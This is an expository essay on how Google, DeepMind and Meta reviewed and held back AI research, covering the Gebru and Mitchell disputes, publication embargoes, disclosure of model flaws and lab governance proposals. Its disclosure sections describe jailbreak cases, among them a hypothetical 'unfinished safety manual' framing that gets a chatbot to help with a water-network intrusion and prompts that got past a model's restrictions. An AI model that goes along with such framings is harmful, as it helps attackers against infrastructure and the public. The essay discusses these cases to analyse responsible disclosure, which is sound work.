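Google has maintained that Gebru resigned. Gebru wrote on Twitter that she had not resigned but had "asked for simple conditions first", according to Information Age's *Google sacks AI expert over research paper*. She had said she would leave if Google refused the conditions, so Dean had some basis for calling it a resignation. But she had not given a date and expected to discuss one after her holiday. Google chose the date and cited her conduct as a reason, as an employer does when dismissing someone. The fairest short description is probably that she was dismissed after threatening to resign.

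### Dean's objections

In an email to staff, Dean wrote that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". He said the authors had shared it only a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers' comments. He also said they had ignored research showing how to make large models more efficient and less biased.

The complaint about timing is weak, because Google had approved the paper, and whoever approved it could have told the authors to wait. Vice reported that Gebru's colleagues found in the company's data that 41% of approvals came after the deadline, so Google can't have enforced its two-week rule very strictly. Dean was right, however, that nobody could have carefully checked the draft, which had 128 references, in a day.

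MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reported that some of those references were to the kinds of work Dean said were missing, though Gebru and her co-authors argued that such efforts had not gone far enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The conference's independent reviewers later accepted the paper. Missing citations are common and can usually be fixed in an afternoon, and VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) reported that, according to colleagues, more than a month remained before the final version was due.

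### A critical paper with a real mistake

Dean made a better argument than the one about citations when he told a staff meeting in February 2021 that it was a problem to cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred". He was right about the number. Two months later, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), which he co-wrote, calculated that the 284-tonne estimate was 88 times too high for Google.

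The estimate was for a neural architecture search, in which a computer tries thousands of model designs. Google's researchers had tested the designs on a small task and built only the best at full size. Strubell's team assumed that Google had trained every design at full size, which made the estimate 18.7 times too high. The team also assumed ordinary chips and an average American data centre, but Google's were almost five times as efficient. Patterson (2022) gives the actual figure as 3.2 tonnes in *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*. That is less than an average person emits in a year, but readers of Bender and Gebru's paper would have thought the search emitted as much as 57 people do.

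The mistake was understandable because Bender, Gebru and their colleagues were citing a published study, and Dean and his co-authors conceded that it was hard to get the number right from what Google had made public. The general worry about large models still applied after the correction. Dean and his co-authors estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted 552 tonnes, almost twice the disputed figure, although Google's own large models had emitted far less.

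The paper criticised Google's technology and got a figure wrong that was important to its environmental argument. A reviewer concerned only with quality would have sent the authors the correct figure and asked them to use it. Google instead gave them a choice between withdrawing the paper and removing the names of Google employees. Removing the names would not have corrected the figure, and the published version still contains the 284 tonnes.

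This suggests that Google cared more about its association with the paper than about the error. A company can reasonably refuse to put its name to bad work, so concern for quality and concern for reputation can lead to the same decision. Google's motive would be clearer if we knew how it would have treated the opposite mistake, such as a paper that said a search emitted 3 tonnes when the true figure was 284, and concluded that large models were harmless. If a manager would have given the researchers a week to withdraw that paper and refused to show them her objections, Google was applying a harsh standard consistently. But if she would have asked for a correction, Google was holding its critics to a stricter standard. No public evidence shows how Google handled such a paper, but Le Roux's experience makes the second possibility more likely.

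### Mitchell's dismissal and the new rules

In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of its network. It told Fortune that her account had been used to take thousands of files and share them with outside accounts (*Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*, 2021). Sources at Google told Simonite that she had used a script to retrieve notes about alleged discrimination from her work email. Google dismissed her on 19 February for breaking its code of conduct and security policies, including by removing confidential business documents.

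Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. Both accounts could be true, since she could have broken the security rules by copying files for that purpose. Google's stated reason for dismissing Mitchell did not involve the paper, and there is no public proof that the paper was the real reason, but Google had ordered her to remove her name from it. The paper appeared in March with four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and a note that an employer had required some of the seven authors to remove theirs. Within three months Google had removed both leaders of the team that studied the harms of its technology, which gave the remaining members reason to be careful, whatever the grounds.

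On the day of Mitchell's dismissal, Google's research executives promised staff a better review process. Dean admitted that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing" and had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Teams were testing a questionnaire to assess a project's risks and guide its authors through the reviews. Google planned to introduce it everywhere by the end of June and expected most papers to need no extra vetting. Ghahramani told the meeting that Google had to get comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research. Soga TV's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits* reported that Google had also decided to have human resources staff review "sensitive" departures.

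A questionnaire at the start of a project is better than an order to withdraw the paper at the end. But a Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would also need more input from lawyers and product teams, who have the most to lose from an unfavourable result. Neither Simonite nor BusinessLIVE mentions any new right for authors to see objections to their work or to appeal.

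### A record that outsiders could check

Gebru asked Google to name everyone it had consulted. Scientific journals usually withhold reviewers' names so that reviewers can be frank, but authors receive the comments in writing and know which editor made the decision. Google could have done the same without exposing any junior employee who had criticised a well-known colleague.

A reviewer giving written reasons would have to identify the passage, the ground for the objection, the evidence and the change that would resolve it. This would be easy for the objection to the 284-tonne figure. The reviewer would quote the sentence, give quality as the ground, attach Google's measurement of 3.2 tonnes and ask for a correction. The objection "too bleak" would be much harder to write this way, because the reviewer would have to find a false or unsupported sentence or else admit that the objection was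 to the tone.

When a company names who made a decision, outsiders can ask what those people stood to lose. Dean eventually told staff that he and Kacholia had made the decision, but Google did not reveal which product leaders had advised them. If the head of search had asked for the paper's withdrawal, outsiders would reasonably have suspected a commercial motive, even if his comments about the citations were correct.

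An appeal would have let someone else judge whether withdrawal was a sensible response to the mistake. Dean could not have heard it because he had made the decision, and his superior, Sundar Pichai, was responsible for the search business. Google would therefore probably have needed two or three outside scientists to hear it, all required to keep any confidential material in the draft secret.

Even then, a manager could record a scientific reason for a decision she had made to protect the company. One file would not be enough to show this, but a few years of files might be. Suppose Google had blocked 20 of 100 critical papers for poor citations and only 2 of 100 favourable ones. If outside referees read all 200 without knowing Google's decisions and found the citations equally good in both groups, citation quality could not explain the difference. The files would also have to include projects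 that researchers gave up after talking to the public relations team, because a count of papers would miss them.

Google had little reason to publish such records voluntarily, but journals and conferences could have asked for them, since its researchers wanted to publish there. In April 2021 some founding editors of a new journal of AI ethics called on industry researchers to disclose who had vetted their work and how. A group of Google employees wanted conferences to go further and refuse to review any paper that corporate lawyers had edited, according to VentureBeat's *Google employee group urges Congress to strengthen whistleblower protections for AI researchers*. A ban would have punished the wrong people, including Carlini, who had objected to the lawyers' edits but could not have published his finding about personal data under such a rule. Disclosure would have let him publish it and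 tell his readers what the lawyers had changed.

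## Holding back papers for competitive or safety reasons

In the disputes of 2020 and 2021, Google's managers seem to have worried mostly about papers that would embarrass the company. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they also had to worry that a rival could build a product from a good paper.

### Why companies gave their research away

For years Jeff Dean ran Google's AI research rather like a university department. His staff published nearly 500 studies between 2019 and early 2023, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*.

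Publishing helped Google recruit. Many of the scientists it wanted could have worked at a university, and researchers who can't publish have little to show their next employer. Famous papers also gave a lab a reputation that attracted more good people, and outsiders checked the work for free. Joelle Pineau, who used to lead Meta's FAIR lab, argues in Amii's *Why every AI lab must open its doors* that sharing models lets other researchers find flaws and reduce risks. Publishing did Google little commercial harm while it earned its money from advertising, because rival labs that read its papers didn't take its customers.

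Google's 2017 paper on the transformer changed that calculation, though it took five years. Earlier language models mostly processed a sentence one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, so developers can spread the work over many chips and train on far more text. OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model in 2018, and the T in ChatGPT stands for transformer.

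At a meeting in February 2023, Dean told his staff that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. He said that from then on Google would share papers only after turning the work into products. Two people with knowledge of the meeting described it to the Post.

Dean had a point, but Google had the same five years to build a chatbot, so publication is only part of the reason OpenAI did so first. A short delay can protect a product that is about to launch, but it does much less to protect a basic idea whose value nobody has yet recognised. If Google had held the transformer paper for six months, it would have appeared at the end of 2017, still almost five years before ChatGPT. Dean's rule would have held it longer, perhaps until 2019, when Google put BERT, which is a transformer, into its search engine.

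### DeepMind's embargo

Dean's rule applied to Google's research division while DeepMind was still separate. In April 2025, two years after the merger, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its own rules. Seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy (*DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, The Next Web, 2025). Researchers needed several approvals, and some papers were held back for six months (*Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). Mora explains in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that the delay applied to papers on generative AI that the lab considered "strategic".

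Google DeepMind was most reluctant to release work that competitors could use or that showed Gemini in a poor light. According to researchers cited in Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, it also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. One employee told the Financial Times that the lab had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked like a hostile act. If the employee's account is true, the lab was protecting its reputation more than its competitive position, since a company that cared only about beating OpenAI would have had good reason to publish the paper.

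DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. A person close to the lab denied that it blocked papers on security flaws and said it routinely published them under a responsible disclosure policy, which requires researchers to give the affected company a chance to fix a flaw first. According to *Shifting Tides*, a summary on the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us, the lab's side also said that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that under the new rules researchers learned early on what they would be able to publish.

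Early notice saves researchers wasted work, but it can also end a project before there is a draft to argue about, as Google's "sensitive topics" consultations could in 2020.

All of these articles repeat one newspaper's reporting, so they count as one source. Nicholas Carlini, the researcher who had objected to lawyers' edits in 2021, provides some separate support. Four weeks before the Financial Times story, Carlini (2025) explained in *Career Update* why he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years. He wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" since he joined, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through, regardless of the rules.

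Carlini was leaving for a competitor, Anthropic, and kept the details of his complaints private. Still, he put his name to the account, and he praised his colleagues and immediate managers while blaming the lab's leaders. He could also risk being stubborn because he had other offers. A new recruit with the same results might have given up after the second refusal, so the papers DeepMind did publish probably make its review look easier to pass than it was.

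He complained about secrecy and also wanted papers without "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief", which is close to what he had said in 2021. The competitive review seems to have supplemented the older checks for embarrassment.

Little has emerged about the policy since. In August 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) still described the rules as the Financial Times had reported them and mentioned no relaxation. That month Helen King promised her responsibility team that publishing outside the company would remain important, but she was speaking only about that team's future. The embargo probably still applied in late 2026, but the public evidence for its exact terms is more than a year old.

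Nolan also reported figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where researchers work. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and his researchers thought the rules might have weakened one of the lab's main attractions.

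Limits on publishing may have led some researchers to leave Google, but where they went suggests that other things mattered more. Of those who left over the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. None of the three publishes its best training methods, and Meta had tightened its own publication review. A researcher who mainly wanted to publish everything would have done better at a university. The current and former staff whom Nolan interviewed talked about money, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. One former engineer came closer to Hurd's explanation, saying that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

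### The extra review at FAIR

FAIR had less to protect than DeepMind and a stronger tradition of openness. Its researchers developed PyTorch, a free software library that much of the field uses to build neural networks, and released several of their models. In autumn 2025, The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group* reported that FAIR's papers would need an additional review. Two people described the new rule, and six said some members of the group saw it as a restriction on their freedom. Meta had been pushing FAIR to contribute more to its products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors.

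The review bothered Yann LeCun, FAIR's co-founder and chief scientist, so much that he talked to colleagues in September about possibly giving up the post, according to two people. He was also reacting to Meta's choice of Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*.

The Information's sources complained of an extra review, but Meta denied only a ban. A spokesperson called research one of the main pillars of Superintelligence Labs and said that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing", as translated in heise's *FAIR*. A company could truthfully say this even if it added a reviewer, held a paper for four months and asked the authors to remove the section on training data.

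At the VivaTech conference in 2026, LeCun said he left Meta partly because of pressure on FAIR to serve the company's short-term goals and talk of restricting publications, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Since he cited only talk of restrictions, he may have left over ones he expected rather than ones already in place. Nothing public shows how many papers the review has stopped or delayed, or for how long.

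He also described how Meta decided to release its Llama 2 model in 2023. The company's leaders argued about it every week, with LeCun and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, strongly in favour. Mark Zuckerberg then said they would release it and asked them to tell him how. LeCun got the openness he wanted because Zuckerberg agreed with him, and he could not hold the company to it when its priorities changed.

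### What the counts can show

If companies are withholding a lot of research, one might expect fewer papers from them. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of empirical papers at five AI conferences with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell through 2024. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of AI papers with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 9% in 2022, but had been declining since 2020.

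The new rules came too late to have caused the declines. Both declines began before ChatGPT was released, and both data sets end before the Financial Times and The Information published their stories.

Companies' share of papers can also fall while they publish more. If a conference grows from 4,000 papers to 12,000 while the number from companies doubles from 1,200 to 2,400, their share drops from 30% to 20%. Something like this may have happened, because AI preprints, papers that authors put online before formal review, surged after ChatGPT, with universities contributing the most (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026, *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*). Companies may also have moved from conferences to preprints, which are quicker and cheaper. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers* gives this possible move as a reason not to read the decline in funding as a retreat from research.

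An embargo is particularly hard to detect by counting papers. A lab that finishes ten strategic papers a month and starts a six-month embargo in January would release none of that year's papers until July, and only 60 by the end of the year, instead of 120. The next year it would release 120, as many as before the embargo, so the annual count would not reveal that every paper was coming out six months late.

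The contents of published papers can change too. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* found that industry papers now document their methods better than academic papers in several respects, a reversal from earlier in the decade. It suggests this may be because the remaining industry papers are essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds. That would fit a company that publishes papers containing no commercial secrets and withholds the rest, but this is a guess.

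Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), dataset size or training time for several of their largest models. A company can leave all of these out of even a very long report on a model, so a list of the omissions would show more about its secrecy than the report's length would.

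Open models are even harder to count than papers, because "open" has no agreed meaning. Meta calls its Llama models open source, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition, disagrees, partly because Meta gives no information about the training data. Even without a count, it is clear enough that Meta has become less open. By mid-2026, French Tech Journal was writing that the company had "clammed up" and that Chinese labs led in open models.

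### When delay protects the public

Some findings are dangerous to publish immediately, whoever owns the lab. If a researcher discovers a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to produce a toxin, anyone who reads her paper can use it the same day, while the developer may need weeks to repair the model. Security researchers have long faced this problem with ordinary software. They usually tell the developer privately, set a deadline, often 90 days, and publish when the flaw is fixed or the time runs out.

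The deadline matters because attackers are looking for flaws too. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that an attacker finds the sentence independently. The cumulative chance is about 14% after three months, 26% after six and 46% after a year. If the developer fixes the model in the first month, further secrecy protects few of its users and leaves other developers unaware that their own models may have the same flaw.

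Some flaws can't be repaired, because once a company has released a model's weights, people can keep using the old copy. A finding may also be dangerous in itself, such as a new route to a pathogen that a model has worked out. A fixed embargo doesn't help in these cases, because the details will be as dangerous in six months as they are today. It is better to publish that the danger exists, give the details to the few people who can reduce it, and withhold them from everyone else indefinitely.

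### A flaw in a rival's model

Suppose a researcher at a company-owned lab finds that a rival's chatbot will help someone break into a water company's network if the request looks like an unfinished safety manual. The trick works in 40 of 200 attempts on the rival's chatbot and 4 of 200 on her own company's model.

A manager who thinks only about competition would tell nobody outside the company. He would use the trick to improve his own model, and might publish later if the rival still had the flaw. His colleague in communications would worry that the paper looked like an attack on a competitor, which might respond with its own. She would also dislike the 4 in 200 figure. A colleague concerned only with public safety would send the exact wording to the rival that day.

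| Decision | Competition alone | Reputation alone | Public safety alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish today? | No | No | No |
| Tell the rival today? | No | Perhaps, as a courtesy | Yes |
| Publish once both models are fixed? | Only if the method gives rivals nothing useful | Preferably without the company's own result | Yes, with both results |
| Publish if the rival has done nothing after 90 days? | Yes, if the company's own model is fixed | Probably not | Usually a warning, without the exact wording |

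All three would hold the paper back at first, so an outsider who knows only that it is late can't tell why. It would help more to know whether the company told its rival about the problem, and whether it published the paper after the problem was fixed.

An attacker can keep trying, so a trick that works on the company's model 2% of the time has a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 attempts, if each attempt is independent. Although the communications department would see that model as ten times safer than the rival's, the company's users and the public need the flaw fixed almost as badly as the rival's users do.

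It is hard to tell whether DeepMind blocked the paper on ChatGPT for safety reasons or to avoid looking hostile to OpenAI, because the Financial Times did not establish whether OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities. If it had, there was little safety reason to withhold the paper, and the fear of looking hostile would have been decisive. If it hadn't, DeepMind may have been following its disclosure policy, while the employee heard mainly about the fear of looking hostile.

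In June 2026, the US government learned of a flaw in Claude Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had used specific prompts to get around some of the model's restrictions. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, talked to officials, including the Treasury secretary, and the Wall Street Journal reported that these discussions prompted the Trump administration to act. It ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to a restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched both off for everyone, according to Sherwood News.

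Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had money to lose from the episode, but it also sells its own AI models. Its motives would have looked mixed even if they were entirely public-spirited. Anthropic said the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow flaw. If that was all it received, its engineers had less to work with than a normal private report would have given them. Anthropic also said the same technique could affect other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If so, the developers of those models needed the details too.

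### Safety research that arrives late

Most safety research doesn't explain how to carry out an attack. It might show that a popular test misses deception, or that a safeguard stops working in long conversations. Delaying such a paper protects hardly anyone, and other labs keep making the mistake. If four labs each release a model every two months and all rely on the faulty test, they will release 12 models during a six-month embargo without knowing about the flaw. Researchers at the other three labs may also spend those months rediscovering it.

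Carlini thinks that research on security and flaws in machine learning should be open by default. He argues that no one yet knows how to make these models secure and that no single organisation will work it out alone. He also thinks safety should not be a competitive advantage, and he believed Anthropic shared this view when he joined. He admitted that he had received special treatment there and did not know whether others would get the same assurances.

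A researcher whose paper is stuck has few good ways around the review. She can raise the matter internally, and Google says its staff have dedicated channels for that. She can resign, but the results stay with the company. In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, as IBTimes UK explains. To qualify, the worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a specified kind of failure, such as a crime or a danger to health and safety. Evidence that a released model helps people make toxins might well meet that test, but evidence that a standard safety test becomes unreliable as models improve probably wouldn't, even if the problem affected many more models.

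### Keeping what the company paid for

The usual defense of holding back papers is that the research belongs to the company, which paid for the salaries and the chips. In a Science article quoted on the blog Roughly Daily, one interviewee said, "The company's job is to advance money." The article covered a study of how much AI start-ups publish, but the argument applies at least as well to Google and Meta, which answer to shareholders. A company would also have less reason to fund research if competitors could use every discovery immediately.

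This argument is persuasive for training methods. Google doesn't owe OpenAI a faster way to train a model, and six months is a modest head start in an industry where many companies never publish their methods. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she could hardly imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, so readily under the new rules. But the reported embargo covered strategic work on generative AI and may not have applied to AlphaFold. Staffing may be the greater threat to such projects, since researchers moved to other work may have no time to write papers about them. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the original AlphaFold paper within a year, some of them to work related to Gemini.

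Ownership is a weaker argument for keeping quiet about flaws, because other people bear the risk. A carmaker may keep its engine design secret, but if it learns that the brakes fail in the rain, paying for the test doesn't entitle it to say nothing. The same is true if it finds a flaw in a component that its competitors also use.

Much AI research improves both safety and capability. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers was partly a safety technique, meant to make models do what their users wanted, but it also made ChatGPT far more useful and so more profitable. If Google made a similar discovery today, a manager and a safety researcher could honestly disagree about whether it was "strategic" or something every lab needs. Sometimes they could publish the evidence of the problem and the test for it immediately, and withhold the most valuable details of the solution for six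 months. That would be harder when the solution is the only convincing evidence that the problem exists, and the company would still decide what to withhold.

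## Binding rules or influence from inside: the argument and its tests

A company that owns a lab normally makes the final decisions about the lab's papers, customers and releases. DeepMind's founders once thought a binding structure was the remedy, but one of them, Demis Hassabis, has since given up on that idea. He thinks a lab gets more from its parent by earning its trust and taking part in its decisions. Alex Turner, the researcher who resigned over the Pentagon agreement, thinks Hassabis's own experience proves him wrong.

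### The case for a binding structure

The case for a binding structure rests on three claims: a parent can revoke any promise that it alone controls, profit and safety will eventually conflict, and people with no stake in the profit will then decide better than people who have one. If all three are true, a parent should hand its most dangerous decisions to people it cannot overrule. It should do so early, because once a conflict has begun, the parent will have a reason to refuse.

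A parent company can revoke its own promises, but the consequences may deter it. It could lose researchers and customers, and people would be slower to believe its next promise. Google left DeepMind largely alone while Larry Page was in charge, though no contract forced it to. But this protection is weakest when a lab most needs it. If breaking a promise would cost a company $50 million in lost goodwill, the company would probably keep the promise if it stood to gain $10 million by breaking it, but not if it stood to gain $1 billion.

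A better objection is that some promises should be revocable, because a parent that can't change a structure alone can't correct mistakes in it alone either. For example, DeepMind's 2014 promise to keep its technology away from intelligence agencies would have stopped it from helping one find a hostage.

Dangerous products are often bad for business, but profit and safety can still conflict because a company doesn't pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone carry out an attack that does $200 billion of damage, an expected damage of $200 million. If the courts would make the company pay 5% of that, its expected cost is $10 million. A three-week delay that removed the danger would cost it $50 million in sales. A manager who thinks only about profit would launch without the delay, even though it would prevent expected damage worth four times the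 lost sales. Stricter liability would bring the company's expected cost closer to society's without any new board, provided the company could afford to pay.

The hardest claim to defend is that people with no stake in the profit will decide better. They usually know less about the model and depend on the company's staff for what they do know. Sergey Brin objected that outsiders serve their own reputations. A professor on a safety board might vote against a release because her colleagues would blame her for a disaster, while nobody would thank her for a useful model that came out on time. But Google's executives have reputations to protect too, as well as shares. Brin's objection is therefore a better reason to doubt that outsiders are neutral than to prefer insiders. The nine-seat board that DeepMind once discussed with Google would have included both insiders and outsiders.

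### Why Hassabis changed his mind

Years of negotiations, recounted in Mallaby's biography, left Hassabis sceptical of formal safeguards. He now says that at the decisive moment, a board overseeing a lab "probably wouldn't do the right thing". He also thinks that limits set years ahead turn out to be the wrong ones, and that negotiating over distrust destroys the trust the two sides have. He decided to focus instead on "creating real trust" with Google.

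DeepMind's history partly supports his point about drawing lines. The 2014 agreement reportedly gave the ethics board control only over AGI, and Google's 2018 list of banned uses was a poor fit for a general-purpose model. Microsoft and OpenAI also had to keep renegotiating their AGI clause.

All of these were attempts to specify in advance what a company may do. A governance structure can instead specify who decides what it may do. Nine directors with authority over DeepMind's releases would not have needed a definition of AGI to vote on Gemini. Hassabis's objection is therefore stronger against contracts than against boards.

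His worry about trust is familiar from ordinary negotiations. Suppose a lab asks for the right to leave if its parent sells a model to an army. The parent's lawyers wonder whether the lab is planning to leave anyway, and advise against giving the lab a new data centre until the contract is settled. The lab takes the delay as proof that it needs the clause, and both sides end up worse off although each has behaved sensibly.

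Hassabis did well for a time after he stopped negotiating. In 2023, two years after the talks ended, Google put him in charge of Google Brain's researchers as well as his own. It would have been unlikely to do so if he had still been trying to leave. But this kind of trust is personal. Since August 2026 Hassabis has only advised the lab, and his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, is not obliged to take his advice.

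Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, made a different argument for working from inside in a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. He thinks it is fairly clear what safety work to do, and that the bigger challenge is getting it done within the competing constraints of an AI company. Helping with that takes knowledge an outside director mostly lacks, such as which team is short of chips this month. Shah also argued that people concerned about safety should stop seeking commitments from companies and build up expert oversight instead. This only partly supports Hassabis's approach, because an expert overseer needs some right to see what the company is doing.

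### Turner's reply and his review body

Turner accepts that a board might fail in a crisis, but replies that an executive faces the same crisis in private and with worse incentives. The executive owns shares, would have to oppose colleagues he likes, and identifies with the company. If a board gives way, there is at least a vote that someone may later ask about. Turner also points out that Hassabis came to prefer trust only after Pichai had refused him independence. That is a reason to suspect that Hassabis adopted the view to console himself, although people do learn from failed negotiations.

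Turner treated the Pentagon agreement as the test of whether influence from inside works. Hassabis was in a position to influence Google, and the company still accepted terms that put no binding limits on autonomous weapons or surveillance. This is strong evidence about one decision but weaker evidence about Hassabis's influence in general, because the public doesn't see when an executive talks his superior out of a bad contract. That secrecy is also a problem for Hassabis's argument, because outsiders who can't tell an effective insider from an ineffective one have little reason to rely on either.

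Turner's alternative, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, sets two standards for sales to armies, police forces and intelligence agencies. A person must exercise real control over each decision to use force, and nobody may use the company's AI to profile individuals from bulk data unless those individuals are already specific subjects of investigation. A seven-member review body would judge contracts against these standards. At least four members would come from AI research, two from the teams that sell to or work with governments (at Google, the cloud business), and one from another field, such as the law of war.

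The review body could not block a contract. For sensitive contracts, it would have ten business days to reach a finding, starting once the reviewers had all the documents. Turner's text also allows an extension of another ten days, so delays could exceed the ten-day cap he describes. If the reviewers found that a contract broke a standard, it could not go ahead until the chief scientist or the chief executive had either acted on the finding or explained in writing why the company would proceed anyway. A yearly report to all AI staff would include the number of times this had happened.

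Members from the cloud business would have to recuse themselves from reviews of their own teams' contracts. A finding about weapons would go to a committee of the company's board of directors if five of the seven members still supported it after reading the explanation, but a finding about surveillance would need six. The two cloud members could therefore together keep a surveillance finding from reaching the directors, but not a weapons finding that the other five supported. An employee assigned to a project could ask whether leadership had overridden a finding on it, and could then refuse to work on the project.

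Google's chief scientist would appoint the body's members, and Turner hoped that Jeff Dean, who then held that post, would agree to do so. Dean left in August 2026. Under Turner's rules, the body's chair would have taken over Dean's powers, so that Google could not have gained control by appointing a more compliant chief scientist.

If Google had adopted the plan in March, the reviewers would probably have objected to the April agreement with the Pentagon, because Turner would allow only narrow models, built for tasks such as translation, on networks that the company can't monitor. Pichai could still have signed the agreement after writing his explanation. Months later, the staff would have read that leadership had overridden one finding, but not what the reviewers had said. A company lawyer would attend the body's meetings to keep its records confidential under legal privilege, and the company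 could choose when to reveal them. Turner presents this as an advantage for the company, which could use the records to defend itself in court, but it would also make the records harder for outsiders to check.

Google could also abolish the body by giving AI staff 30 days' notice and telling them about any unresolved findings. The body's authority is therefore delegated, though these requirements would make it embarrassing for Google to take that authority back. Turner and Hassabis are closer here than their quarrel suggests. Both leave the final decision with Google's leaders and hope to influence it, but Turner wants several hundred people to see what the leaders decide.

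### Outside reviewers at DeepMind Health

DeepMind had already tried something similar in its health work, which included Streams, an app that alerted doctors and nurses to patients with kidney injuries. London's Royal Free hospital had supplied the records of about 1.6 million patients for testing the app. When DeepMind set up its health division in February 2016, it also appointed a panel of outside reviewers. According to the panel's second annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018), the nine reviewers signed no confidentiality agreements and could hire any expert they liked at DeepMind's expense. Their only duty was to publish a report each year.

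The reviewers used these rights to commission a security test, which found some minor vulnerabilities that DeepMind then dealt with, and to hire a lawyer to examine DeepMind's handling of patient data. In 2017 they urged DeepMind to publish its future contracts with public bodies, and it put its next two hospital agreements for Streams online. When they criticised its lack of contact with patients, it set up a patient group and held a series of public events. They later called this the most radical transformation in DeepMind Health's work. So people with no stake in the profit, no veto and only modest resources improved the company's conduct, which is hard to reconcile with Brin's view that outsiders mainly serve themselves.

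The panel was not completely independent. By 2018 DeepMind had agreed to pay each reviewer about £6,000 a year, and its head of applied AI had the final say over new members. The reviewers also agreed to give DeepMind five working days' notice of anything they meant to publish outside the annual report.

In June 2018 the reviewers asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet ordered it to do something it had promised not to do. Much of their work concerned ethical promises that went further than the law, and they asked of these promises, "could this all be ended?" They did not believe DeepMind had a hidden agenda, but they urged it to entrench its separation from Alphabet so that its promises would still hold under new owners or managers. In its published response, DeepMind (2018) said it was working on its longer-term business model and would share its ideas later.

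The answer came five months later, on 13 November, when Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google, where they expected it to help far more patients. (Dominic King worked on DeepMind's health projects and is not the Helen King who leads Google's responsibility team.) Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reported that DeepMind then scrapped the panel, at least in its existing form, because the panel was too focused on Britain for an international business. This was a reasonable complaint about the panel's membership, but DeepMind could have addressed it by adding reviewers from other countries, much as Google could have replaced Musk and Hoffman on the ethics board in 2015.

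One set of obligations outlasted the move because it came from a regulator, which Alphabet could not dissolve as it could a panel that DeepMind had created. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, had ruled in 2017 that the Royal Free broke the law when it gave DeepMind the records. After the announcement, the commissioner's office said it expected the measures from its audits to stay in place.

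### Google's council of 2019

Google's own attempt to get outside advice went much worse. Walker (2019) announced an advisory council in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* on 26 March 2019 and named eight members, including an economist, a philosopher and a former American deputy secretary of state. They were to meet four times that year to discuss problems such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary. On 4 April, after an outcry over one member, Google wrote in a note added to the post that the council could not function as the company had wanted and that it was going "back to the drawing board".

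The journalist Kelsey Piper had argued that the council was badly designed, whoever sat on it. In Vox, she called membership an "unpaid, toothless position" and doubted that anyone could understand all of Google's AI work in four meetings. A full-day meeting covering five projects would have given members between one and two hours for each project. DeepMind's health reviewers, by contrast, had one small division to examine and could pay experts to examine it between meetings.

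The council collapsed before its first meeting, so it provides no evidence about whether outsiders make good decisions, but its collapse shows how much it matters who chooses them. Google picked all eight members itself and announced them together. When staff and outsiders objected to one of them, nobody else had enough standing to defend the council. A university or learned society that had helped choose the members might have defended it.

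### OpenAI's directors and Sam Altman

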